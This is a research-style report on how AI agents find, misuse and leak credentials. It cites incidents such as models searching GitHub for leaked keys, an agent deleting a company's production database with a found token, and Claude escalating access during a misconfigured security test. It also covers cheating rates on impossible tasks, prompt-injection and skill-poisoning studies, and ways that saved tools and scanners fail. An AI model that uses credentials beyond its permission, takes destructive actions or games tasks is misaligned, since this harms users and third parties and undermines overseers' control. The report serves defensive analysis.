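Anthropic also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also tested automatic blocking tools on the reported cases and is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for getting around tool restrictions. The tools stopped every case, which is a reasonable minimum but doesn't show how they would handle a new workaround. The training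 changes may matter more in the long run.

Programmers sometimes publish a key online by mistake along with their code. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, reports that OpenAI's models searched for such keys and used them. OpenAI disclosed this in September, in one of six reports on misaligned behavior.

One of the keys belonged to an account at Mailinator, an email service. In *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own*, Kenst (2026) describes receiving OpenAI's notice about it. Kenst owned neither the key nor the code it was in, but had done some work for Mailinator, and OpenAI was looking for somebody who could pass the message on. The notice identified the affected account without repeating the key, which was considerate. The case also shows how hard it can be to find the owner of a stray credential.

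OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organizations by September 25, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* gives a later figure of more than 100. Both counts include other behavior, such as overloading a service or posting messages on public wikis, so they don't measure how many cases involved a credential.

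### When the task is to break in

Models have also used passwords they found during security tests, where the assignment is to break into a system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which a setup error had left Claude connected to the real internet, although its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access.

In one incident, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 got into a real organization's machine and found a file containing a password. It used the password to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and read one person's personal information, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The session ended only when the model used up its text allowance.

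Anthropic missed this incident in its first search of its records and found it in August, about seven months after it happened. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Anthropic has since brought in METR, an independent evaluation group.

These tests are poor evidence of how a model behaves when doing office work, because a security exercise calls for using the passwords it finds. The problem was that Claude tended to disregard or misread signs that the target was real.

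### PocketOS: a found token and a deleted database

The best-known case in ordinary use happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to founder Jer Crane's published account, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

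The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and nobody there had realized that it could also delete volumes. The volume held live customer data, and SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that a single request removed the database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

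PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The deletion isn't in doubt, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some caution about the story, because part of it comes from the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked what had happened, the agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. A model can write a fluent confession by rereading the conversation, so this one is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

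If the token had only been able to edit domains, the delete request would have failed and PocketOS would have kept its database. The agent would still have searched for a token and tried to delete something it didn't understand.

### Okta's tests of OpenClaw

Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested how OpenClaw agents handle credentials when different models run them. Both work for Okta, which sells identity products. One of these is for managing AI agents, so the company has an interest in showing that agents need more control.

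In the test closest to unauthorized use, Kirk and Daly asked an agent to search the social network X on a computer that was logged in to a test account. The agent opened a separate browser profile that wasn't logged in, then accepted a suggestion to copy over the login cookies, the data that keeps a browser signed in. The attempt failed for technical reasons. Because the agent was following a suggestion, this is better evidence that it was willing to reuse a login than that it tends to look for one.

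Most of the other tests were about agents disclosing credentials they could already reach:

- **An inquiry form.** An agent had to fill in an inquiry form on the website of a made-up pie business. It put its whole store of passwords and keys into the email field. The model was a small one whose makers had left out the usual safety training, so the result says little about leading models.
- **A Wi-Fi password.** The user had earlier allowed permanent access to some items in the Mac's password store. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a Wi-Fi password and sent it to an attacker through Telegram.
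- **An email token.** An agent sent the token for a test Gmail account over Telegram, then immediately warned that this was unsafe and advised replacing the token.

In another test, the agent did ask for the X login details it needed, but it asked the user to type them into the Telegram chat. Agents also refused some risky requests, and one began to treat harmless questions about how a login was stored as suspicious and wouldn't answer them.

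Kirk and Daly don't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a rate from these tests. They conclude that companies should limit what an agent can reach instead of relying on the model's judgment. Okta sells products for limiting that access, but the PocketOS case independently supports the conclusion.

### How often does it happen?

No published rate covers found credentials alone. These are the nearest figures:

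| What the testers counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get around a restriction in monitored staff use, including searches for credentials | Claude Mythos Preview, mostly early versions | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Gaining extra access after being blocked, during training | Claude Mythos Preview | About 0.2% of training episodes |
| Cheating on coding tasks that are impossible to solve properly | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50%, or 23% with an instruction not to cheat |
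| Getting around a simulated gym's booking rule | Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 9 of 10 runs |

The last figure comes from the security firm Aikido, as reported in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. The agent exploited a flaw in the booking system and didn't need anyone's key.

The rates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. A completion is a single reply from the model, and an agent may need hundreds of them for one job. If attempts were spread evenly at one in 10,000 replies and a job took 200 replies, about one job in 50 would include an attempt. But Anthropic found that attempts are most common when the model lacks the access its task requires, or when a bug or an outage blocks it. The gym test and the impossible tasks always put an obstacle in the model's way.

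A self-extending agent regularly lacks credentials it needs, so the low overall rate probably understates its risk. Nobody has published the more useful figure, which is how often an agent searches for a missing key instead of asking for one.

### Why do agents do this?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say agents do this mainly to finish the task. After investigating Mythos Preview, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to do what the user had asked by unacceptable means, and wasn't pursuing a hidden goal of its own. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its most serious incident, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Training can encourage this behavior by rewarding a model for finishing a task without penalizing workarounds.

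Unclear instructions explain some of this behavior. When Opus 4.6 was told to report impossible tasks instead of cheating, its cheating rate fell by more than half. But it still cheated on 23 percent of them, and on tasks in graphical programs it often used workarounds even when its instructions discouraged them. Mythos Preview used workarounds less often and followed such instructions better. Confusion also doesn't explain the GitHub case well, because the model was aware that the token was someone else's. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during some of its unwanted actions, it found signs that the model represented them as rule violations, even when its written reasoning didn't mention this.

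Easy access to credentials explains the damage agents do better than it explains why they search for credentials. The agent at PocketOS could delete the volume only because a powerful token was in a file. But early versions of Mythos Preview searched for credentials in places where no one had left any out for them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a milder case that came from a security vendor. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find its settings file, so it read all the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords.

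An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give an agent a task that needs a key it doesn't have, leave a key clearly labeled with another person's name on the machine, and change one thing at a time:

- If a plain rule such as "use only the credentials supplied for this task" nearly ended the behavior, unclear instructions would be the main cause.
- If the agent used a key in its working folder but never searched for a hidden one, the main problem would be keys left within reach.
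- If it broke the rule and searched widely even though it could easily ask the user, eagerness would be the best explanation.

Anthropic has run a similar test. It made computer tasks impossible and planted obvious ways to cheat, such as a password that would get past a login page. Opus 4.6 cheated slightly less often than its predecessor. However, Anthropic grouped the passwords with other ways to cheat, so the result doesn't show how often the model used a planted password.

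Developers needn't wait for the answer before clearing stray keys off a machine, since an agent can't use a key that isn't there.

### A found key inside a saved tool

In the Slack case, the model used the token for one message. A self-extending agent could have saved the same command as a tool named search_knowledge_base, with a description of what it searches but no mention of whose token it uses. This did not happen in any of the incidents above, but the agents described earlier already have everything they need to do it.

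In the next session, the model would read the tool's name and description and call it like any other tool. It wouldn't have to search for a token or consider whether it was allowed to use one, because an earlier session had already dealt with that. A monitor that looks for credential searches could catch the problem only when the agent wrote the tool, because later sessions would contain only ordinary tool calls. Any other agent that shared the library would get the same access, and the messages would keep appearing under the user's name.

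The tool would keep working until the token expired or somebody revoked it. When the tool stopped working, the agent might well look for another token to fix it.

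## How often do agent tools leak the credentials they hold?

A saved tool can also leak a key that its user supplied on purpose. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from skills published for others to install. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that about 3 percent of the skills they sampled exposed a credential. Most of these leaks were accidents, and the most common accident was a script that printed the key.

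### Testing 17,022 skills

Chen and colleagues used SkillsMP, an open marketplace that listed 170,226 skills on February 12, 2026. They took a random tenth of them and narrowed the sample in stages:

| Stage | What the researchers did | Skills left |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Drew one skill in ten at random | 17,022 |
| Search | Looked for signs of credentials in the text and code, and kept the skills that seemed to handle one in a risky way | 3,156 |
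| Test | Ran each skill in a sandbox with false credentials | 1,427 |
| Review | Compared what each skill did with what its instructions promised | 520 |

To test the skills, they ran them with Claude Code and placed false keys in environment variables, settings files and each skill's inputs. Each key had a unique marker, so if it turned up in network traffic, a file or printed output, they could trace it to the skill.

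Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a prompt injection, such as a web page containing an instruction to output the API key. A skill was then reviewed if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one run with an injection.

Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills by hand. They cleared 907 that sent credentials only to destinations that were disclosed and necessary for the skill to work. The remaining 520 made up 3.1 percent of the sample and contained 1,708 issues. The researchers judged 437 of them to be carelessly written and 83 to be malicious. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker.

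The paper describes 466 of the 520 skills as leaking during normal use, which seems to conflict with its test results. Of the 520, 237 showed signs of a leak in at most one of the three ordinary runs and were included only because of a run under attack. The other 283 leaked repeatedly without an attacker.

The study could also have missed leaks. The code search covered one function at a time and didn't track keys copied into other variables, and each sandbox run had a two-minute limit.

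### Why the code isn't enough

Chen and colleagues had to read both the instructions and the code to recognize the leak in 397 of the 520 skills (76.3 percent). The code alone was enough in 107, and the instructions alone in 16.

A currency converter's code reads RATES_API_KEY and sends it to the exchange-rate provider, as it should. The same lines in a skill for styling slides would be a leak, because styling slides doesn't require that key. A person who saw only the code couldn't tell the two cases apart. A leak can also be split between the instructions and the code. The instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function called sync, which sounds harmless, while the function forwards whatever it receives to an address that isn't in the instructions.

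The percentage is high partly because of how the study defines a leak. Chen and colleagues count exposure as a leak when the skill's stated purpose neither declares nor requires it, so a reviewer has to know that purpose. An ordinary code scanner can still find some of these skills. The text search flagged only 309 of the 3,156 candidates, so at least 88 of the 397 were found through their code alone. But the scanner can't distinguish them from the 907 skills that sent a credential for a good reason.

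### How a printed key reaches the model

The 437 careless skills had 1,371 issues among them, of four kinds:

| Fault | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| The code prints or logs a credential | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 |
| The author wrote a credential into the code, documentation or settings | 249 (18.2%) | 107 |
| The skill passes a credential in an exposed place, such as a command or web address | 110 (8.0%) | 77 |
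| A credential remains in a temporary file, command history or similar leftover | 5 (0.4%) | 5 |

Some skills had more than one fault. The 73.5 percent figure applies only to the careless skills. Printed credentials made up 59 percent of all 1,708 issues, including those in malicious skills.

Suppose the author of a currency script keeps getting an error and wants to check that the script has found the key. The author adds the second line here and forgets to remove it:

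```python
key = os.environ.get("RATES_API_KEY")
print("Using key:", key)
rate = fetch_rate("EUR", "JPY", key)
print(f"{1000 * rate:.0f} JPY")
```

When the author runs the script, the key appears in the author's own terminal, but an agent's software adds everything the script prints to the context window. It does this so that the model can read the total in yen, and the key is included. If the model runs on another company's servers, the software sends the key there with the next call. This is the propagation stage of the five-stage exposure chain described earlier, and a later prompt injection could be the trigger.

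Chen and colleagues found a real case in a skill for Google's office apps. It printed both the access token and the refresh token, so anyone who obtained the output could keep getting new access tokens after the first one expired. An attacker could get the tokens without changing the code, just by requesting that they be shown in the output. The researchers confirmed the leak in their sandbox with a prompt injection.

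### A lower count on another marketplace

In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same fault in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. Their software traced paths in the code from a credential to a print command and flagged 2,511 skills. In 433 of them, the code near the print command also contained signs of a real credential. They read all 433 and confirmed 22 leaks. The others printed something harmless, such as the name of a key or a masked version of it.

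They also checked 100 of the 2,075 flagged skills that had no such signs and found six leaks, which suggests about 125 in that group. That brings the estimate to roughly 150 skills, or 0.3 percent of ClawHub. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 352 skills (2.1 percent) printed credentials, about seven times that rate.

The studies differ in both the marketplaces they covered and their methods. Li and colleagues didn't run the skills to look for this fault, so they may have missed secrets that appear only while a skill runs. Chen and colleagues classed all 237 skills that leaked mainly under attack as vulnerable, but the agent may have caused some of those leaks. Claude Code could read the fake keys in its environment, so a web page telling it to output a key might have succeeded without any fault in the skill.

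A separate experiment by Li and colleagues shows that this confusion can arise. They tested 200 skills with suspected code flaws on an agent running GPT-4o mini, an older model, and gave the agent content containing an attacker's command. The command ran in 97 cases, but in a follow-up test it reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 10. In most of the others, the agent's own shell had run the command before the skill started.

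The share of skills whose own code prints a key is therefore probably below 2.1 percent and may be above 0.3 percent.

### Copies keep old keys alive

After Chen and colleagues reported the 520 skills, SkillsMP removed all the malicious ones, and skill authors cleaned up 91.6 percent of the cases with hardcoded credentials (those written directly into a skill's files). But many of the same credentials were still public in more than 50 forks, which are separate copies of a project on GitHub, usually under somebody else's account. Deleting a key from the original doesn't delete it from a fork, and the fork's owner may never hear about the problem.

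Malicious code also spread through copying. One harmful program appeared in 330 files across 70 projects, under 15 different skill names. When the maintainers of one collection banned the publisher, a search for the skill's original name found only four remaining forks. Copying is also common on ClawHub, where Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills. About a fifth of these groups included skills by different authors.

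Even the original may still contain the key, because Git keeps earlier versions of every file. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company GitGuardian, describes a test in which a key could still be recovered from the history after its owner deleted it in the next change.

The remedy for a leaked credential is to cancel it, as with a key pasted into a chat, but many owners don't. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports a search of a 2025 snapshot of 224 million public projects. In July 2026 the company, which makes software for finding secrets, tested the credentials it had found, and 543,699 still worked. Half of those had been public for more than two years.

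Attackers can now be much faster than that. In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's AI agent searched GitHub, found a leaked secret and signed in to a company's cloud account. According to Help Net Security, the agent was taking data from the company's store of keys five minutes after the search began.

### Are AI-written tools more likely to contain keys?

Chen and colleagues studied published skills, not tools that agents wrote for themselves. Their closest evidence on self-written tools is that 77 of the 107 skills with hardcoded credentials (72 percent) showed signs of AI-assisted development. The signs were mentions of Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT in commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to each change.

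AI tools helped with most of these projects, but keys still ended up in the code. The messages don't show who put them there. A model may have copied a key from the conversation, or a developer may have typed it into a file that a model wrote earlier.

The figure also lacks a comparison group. People who publish skills for AI agents presumably use AI to write many of them. If 72 percent of the skills without hardcoded keys had similar commit messages, the figure would show no connection between AI assistance and leaks.

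Studies comparing AI-generated code with human code disagree, but at least two found fewer apparent credentials in the AI-generated code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined proposed code changes in popular GitHub projects from December 2024 to July 2025. Patterns that looked like hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9 percent of agents' changes and 2.2 percent of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, 3.3 percent, but this was only about eight of 241 changes, and its changes were typically much longer than the others. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) also found fewer hardcoded secrets in AI-generated code than in comparable human code.

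GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), in contrast, reports that commits co-written by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the rate of all public GitHub commits. Both results can be true, because the studies looked at different projects. Kraishan included only those with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), where other developers are likely to check a change. GitGuardian's baseline covers everything public, including beginners' first projects. Commit length may also matter, since longer commits have more room for a secret. GitGuardian notes that the leaks may ultimately reflect human mistakes. Together, these studies don't show that agents in general hardcode keys more often than people do.

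### Which faults carry over to self-written tools

Of these leaks, printing a key is probably the most likely to carry over to tools that agents write themselves. An agent repairs a new tool by reading what the tool prints, so it has a strong reason to print whatever might explain an error. Keys can also be printed when no published skill is involved. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a case from an audit of real agent sessions, where a debugging command listed the programs running on a computer and the commands that started them. One of those commands contained a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and the whole list went into the agent's transcript.

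A hardcoded key is less dangerous in a tool that stays on one computer than in a skill that anyone can download. But the key becomes public if the user later uploads the tool's folder, perhaps with the agent's help.

The 3.1 percent rate doesn't apply directly to tools that agents write for themselves. It includes deliberately malicious skills, and nearly half the sample had little to leak because it contained no sign of a credential. Of the 8,679 skills that did, 437, or about 5 percent, leaked credentials through carelessness. If an agent's own tools leaked at that rate, a library of 20 tools that handle credentials would contain one leaky tool on average. The rate could be lower for an agent that tests its tools carefully and higher for one that debugs by printing everything.

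### Keys in settings files

Agents also keep keys in settings files, which can become public along with the rest of a project. GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. That total covers all kinds of software, not just agents. It was still the company's latest annual figure when *GitGuardian Agents Analysis* (McDaniel, 2026) cited it in October. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from a large number.

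The leaks most closely related to agents are a much smaller group of 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), 2,117 of them, or about 9 percent, were valid. GitGuardian attributes these leaks partly to instructions for MCP servers, which often tell users to put a key directly in the file.

The agent itself can also write a secret into a settings file. If a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again" when Claude Code asks to run a command, the program saves the exact command to the file, including any database password in it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file and 2,539 secrets in them.

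Claude Code tries to keep the file off GitHub by adding it to the developer's personal list of files that Git should ignore. That list isn't copied with the project, so it doesn't protect the file on another computer, and it has no effect on a file that somebody has already committed. Claude had co-written the commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 projects for which Cybernews gives this breakdown. Common scanners often miss these secrets because they search for the distinctive formats of API keys, and a password inside a command can be an ordinary word.

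### OpenClaw pages open to the internet

A configuration file can also leak without anyone uploading it. OpenClaw's owners manage the agent through a control page in a web browser. The exposed control pages that Jamieson O'Reilly found, mentioned earlier, let outsiders read the agent's whole configuration file, including its keys. A quick search turned up hundreds of these pages, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

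Security companies soon counted far more pages that anyone on the internet could reach. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that Censys, which scans the internet, counted more than 21,000 on January 31. Cruz reports in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that Bitsight, which rates companies' security, found more than 30,000 between January 27 and February 8. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard, which also rates companies' security, found control pages at 28,663 internet addresses and flagged 12,812 installations as vulnerable to attacks that run code remotely. Such an attack would generally expose the stored keys.

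These are counts of reachable pages, many of which asked for a password or token rather than showing their keys to any visitor. Cruz explains how an owner could lose that protection. OpenClaw can accept connections only from the computer it runs on, but some owners who wanted to reach their agent from a phone or another computer put a second program in front of OpenClaw to pass on requests from the internet. Each request then appeared to come from OpenClaw's own computer, so OpenClaw could let a stranger in without a password.

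Early versions also let owners turn off the password. The developers removed that option when they renamed the program OpenClaw at the end of January, but the new version still accepted the single letter "a" as a password.

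## Are the tools that agents write for themselves safe to keep and reuse?

A tool that handles its key correctly can still do damage if its code has an ordinary security flaw or the agent uses it for a job it wasn't written for. In the main test of this, which used models that are now old, a judge considered the agents' handling of about two thirds of the tasks unsafe. The researchers designed the tasks to expose such faults, so the share in daily use is probably lower. In nearly half of the unsafe results, the judge found nothing wrong with the saved tool itself.

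### A sharing tool and a financial report

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, illustrate the problem with two requests to share files. In the first, a user wants the poster and agenda for a summer technology event sent to everyone who registered, and tells the agent to use a public link. In the second, the user wants the board to review a draft of the company's internal financial report. The sequence might run like this:

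1. The agent writes a tool that uploads a file, creates a link that anyone can open, and emails the link to a list of people. For a poster, this is fine.
2. The software saves the tool with a description such as "Uploads files and shares them with a list of recipients."
3. When the second request arrives, the model finds that description and calls the tool with the report and the board's addresses.
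4. The board members can open the report, and so can anyone else who gets hold of the link.

The tool did the same thing it did the first time. The choice of a public link came from the first request and is now in code that the model doesn't read when it calls a tool. If the tool's description had mentioned that the link was public, the model could have taken that into account.

Shao and colleagues wrote five such pairs by hand and give detailed records of two, both with GPT-4.1. In one, the agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in postal codes, ages and hospital departments, which together can identify a patient. In the other, the agent wrote a tool that makes two folders identical, then chose it to update one settings file on a live system. The researchers say this would have deleted all the other settings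 files in the folder.

### Twenty-five pairs of tasks

These five pairs show what can go wrong but not how often. To measure that, Shao and colleagues gave an agent 25 other pairs of similar tasks. They modeled the agent on Alita, a system that writes tools as it works and packages them for MCP so it can reuse them. Each pair targets a different security weakness from CWEval, a set of coding problems that test whether AI-written code is secure. The first task is harmless, and the agent may write a tool while doing it. The second contains something a careless tool would handle badly.

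In one pair, the agent wrote a tool to check whether a web address belongs to a given domain. The tool checked only the end of the address, so for example.com it also accepted malicious_example.com. In the second task, the agent reused the tool on a list that included a similar look-alike address, and the tool accepted it. In another pair, a tool for unpacking archives did not check the file paths inside them, so unpacking a specially prepared archive could write a file outside the folder the user had chosen.

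Gemini 2.5 Pro used the record of each second task, along with sample code containing the weakness in question, to judge whether the agent's work was secure. If it wasn't, the model also judged whether the fault lay in the saved tool or in how the agent had used it.

| Model | Unsafe second tasks | Fault in the saved tool | Secure tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
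| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |

The paper's introduction puts unsafe creation and reuse at "over 76%" of cases. That figure is for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight models, and its actual rate was exactly 76 percent (19 of 25 cases). The average was 65.5 percent. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* repeats the higher figure for agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, although the two Gemini models had rates of 60 and 56 percent.

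With only 25 cases per model, a single case shifts a model's result by four percentage points, so the table is a poor guide to which model is safest. The last two columns are more useful. Across all eight models, 131 of 200 second tasks were unsafe. The saved tool had a flaw in 69 of them. In the other 62, the tool was secure but the agent typically left out a check elsewhere in its work, so even a perfect scan of every new tool would not have caught the problem.

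The judging seems fairly reliable. Doctoral students who knew the field also judged all 25 cases for GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. Their agreement with Gemini, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.72 and 0.82, respectively. They didn't judge the cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged its own work and had the lowest unsafe rate. "Unsafe" means only that the judge found a security flaw in the record, not that an attack worked.

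The agent's instructions encouraged it to make tools and finish the job. They included a promised reward for helpful tools and $1,000,000 for a correct solution, but nothing about security. An agent with more careful instructions might have done better.

A more serious gap is that Shao and colleagues didn't test an agent that discarded its first tool and wrote new code for the second task. The same model might well have made the same mistakes in the new code. The experiment shows that these agents often did insecure work when they could reuse their tools, but not how much of the problem came from reuse.

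### Outside code with a hidden malicious part

Agents also build tools from other people's code, such as an existing Pi extension. If the original contains malicious code, the agent has to notice it.

In their second experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, hide harmful code in the files of eight popular programs, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The model disguised the code as something ordinary, such as logging, and produced 814 malicious samples. The researchers then gave each model being tested a whole project as one long text and asked it to package the project as a tool. The correct response was to spot the danger and refuse.

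| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.5% |

According to the paper's introduction, agents failed to reject malicious tools nearly 84 percent of the time. That figure is for the best model, and the average failure rate was about 89 percent. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* cites the same research for a figure of about 93 percent, which probably comes from an earlier version. The current paper also has an inconsistency, since its text attributes the best model's 15.9 percent rejection rate to Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o mini.

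The test made refusal unlikely because it instructed the models to read mainly the readme file, which describes the project, and to use the code only "for reference and for check." An agent that does this will miss most things hidden in code. But the scoring was generous. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked whether the model had detected a security problem or built any security measure into the tool, so a packaged tool with a routine safeguard could have counted as a refusal. And because every sample was malicious, a model that refused everything would have scored 100 percent.

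Shao and colleagues also tested a warning that told the models to assess each project's safety and refuse to package it if they found it unsafe. Refusals of malicious projects rose from 12.0 to 32.1 percent with Qwen3 235B and from 15.9 to 28.9 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both models still packaged more than two thirds of them. The gain was much smaller with Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers suggest that a warning leads a model to apply its existing code-reading skill to security, so it does little for a model that lacks the skill.

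Shao and colleagues propose two checks for tools that agents write themselves. Software would scan a new tool before it was saved. Each time the agent reused the tool, a model would check whether it suited the new task. This second check is meant for cases like the financial report. Shao and colleagues didn't test either check.

### Have newer models improved?

Nobody appears to have repeated these two experiments on current models. Today's models are much better at writing and reading code, so they would probably avoid some of the flaws and find more of the hidden ones. It is less clear that they would notice when a sound tool doesn't suit a new task, because that depends on remembering the assumptions behind the tool.

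The closest newer test is *SEABench* (2026), which looks for unsafe behavior that arises without an attacker, as an agent adapts to please its users or cope with its surroundings. It also has the comparison that Shao and colleagues lacked:

| Agent | Attempts | Safety failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had changed itself | 3,435 | 1,105 | 32.2% |
| Had not changed itself | 3,435 | 833 | 24.3% |

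Agents that had changed themselves failed about a third more often, though they usually also completed more tasks. The stress tests were designed to produce failures, so neither rate describes ordinary use. The totals also combine three models and three areas in which the agents could change, so they don't show the rate for tools alone.

Even tools meant to improve safety can be insecure. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes agents that write guardrail tools, which check whether an action is dangerous before the agent takes it. The researchers used a model to examine these tools for ten common types of security weakness, and it found unsafe code and incomplete checks in some. The researchers recommend that tools be independently checked before they are reused.

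### What changes when the agent keeps a tool

A fault in a discarded script can do harm only while the script runs, but a fault in a saved tool can do harm each time the tool is called, including in later sessions and by other agents that share the library.

How much this matters depends on how often agents reuse their tools. Earlier studies of tool libraries found that some agents hardly do. In the guardrail system, though, the average reuse rate was above 50 percent and reached 85.7 percent in one group of tasks.

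Keeping tools can also make an agent safer. A developer can test a saved tool thoroughly and fix it once for every later use, as Amazon did with its warehouse tools. An agent that writes new code for each use can make a new mistake each time. The benefit depends on someone testing the saved tools, and an agent that saves a tool mid-conversation often skips the testing.

Persistence also helps attackers. A prompt injection normally has to reach the model again in each new conversation, but if the agent saves it as a skill, the attacker needs to succeed only once. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes this risk for agents that learn skills from their own successful work. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026), researchers planted misleading records among those that six systems used to write their skills. When 10 percent of the records were misleading, the harmful behavior ended up in a skill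 in 546 of 600 trials. The researchers did not have to edit any skill files, because the systems wrote the harmful skills themselves.

Libraries also tend to grow, because an agent adds a tool when a task needs it, but removing one takes a separate decision that no task calls for. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* calls this a capability ratchet, after the device that lets a wheel turn only one way, and argues that the process also favors unsafe tools. A sharing tool that checks who may see a file is slower than one that doesn't, and it sometimes blocks the share. If the software keeps whichever tools finish the most tasks, it may drop the one that checks permissions.

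This is plausible, but it rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. The paper cites Shao and colleagues in support, but their tool experiments never had an agent choose between a careful tool and a faster one. The paper also calculates that losing 1 percent of safety with each round of changes adds up to a loss of about 40 percent after 50 rounds. The arithmetic is right, since 0.99 to the power of 50 is about 0.605, but the paper assumes both the 1 percent loss and that nobody repairs anything along the way.

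### Two harmless tools that are harmful together

A growing library creates another risk, which no inspection of a single tool would reveal. Suppose an agent has written two tools for handling invoices:

- **read_file** returns the text of any file in the company's documents folder. It can't contact the outside world.
- **send_email** sends a message to any address. It can't open files.

Each is useful and does only what its description promises. Then a supplier's invoice arrives with a line of hidden text, telling the agent to look up the payroll file and email it to an address that the attacker controls. If the model follows the instruction, the outcome depends on which tools it has:

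| Tools in the library | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| read_file | Nothing directly. The payroll data enters the conversation but has no way out through this tool |
| send_email | Only what is already in the conversation |
| Both | The payroll file |

Neither tool has a bug. The agent might have written them months apart for different tasks, and a reviewer could reasonably have approved each one.

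The number of combinations grows quickly. A library of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 tools make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, not counting larger groups. Testing every combination is infeasible, as *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* concludes, but developers can catch this particular danger without doing so. They can record whether each tool reads private data and whether it can send data out, then watch for tasks in which an agent uses both kinds. This wouldn't catch every harmful combination. For example, a tool that changes file dates and another that deletes old files could together destroy a folder without sending any data out.

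### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

The same paper tests how easily a harmful change can become permanent in two real agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. In June 2026, its researchers ran the latest versions with GPT-5 and tried 40 harmful scenarios three times each.

Hermes can gain a skill in two relevant ways. A user can install one from a shared hub after a scanner checks it. Hermes also runs a background review every few turns of a conversation and saves what it has learned as a skill, which the scanner doesn't check by default. In OpenClaw, the researchers used the route for adding plugins as a user, where each change waits for the user's approval.

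| Route | Check | Scenarios blocked, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, background review | None by default | 0 |
| Hermes, installation from the hub | Scanner | 1 |
| OpenClaw, adding a plugin | The user's approval | 40 |

The scanner never saw the 40 harmful skills from the background review, so the first two rows don't show that it caught one in 40. It stopped one scenario in a separate test of the hub route, where it also flagged three others in one run out of three but didn't stop them. The paper's conclusion says the scanner blocked five of eight payloads, which doesn't match these results and may be left over from an earlier draft.

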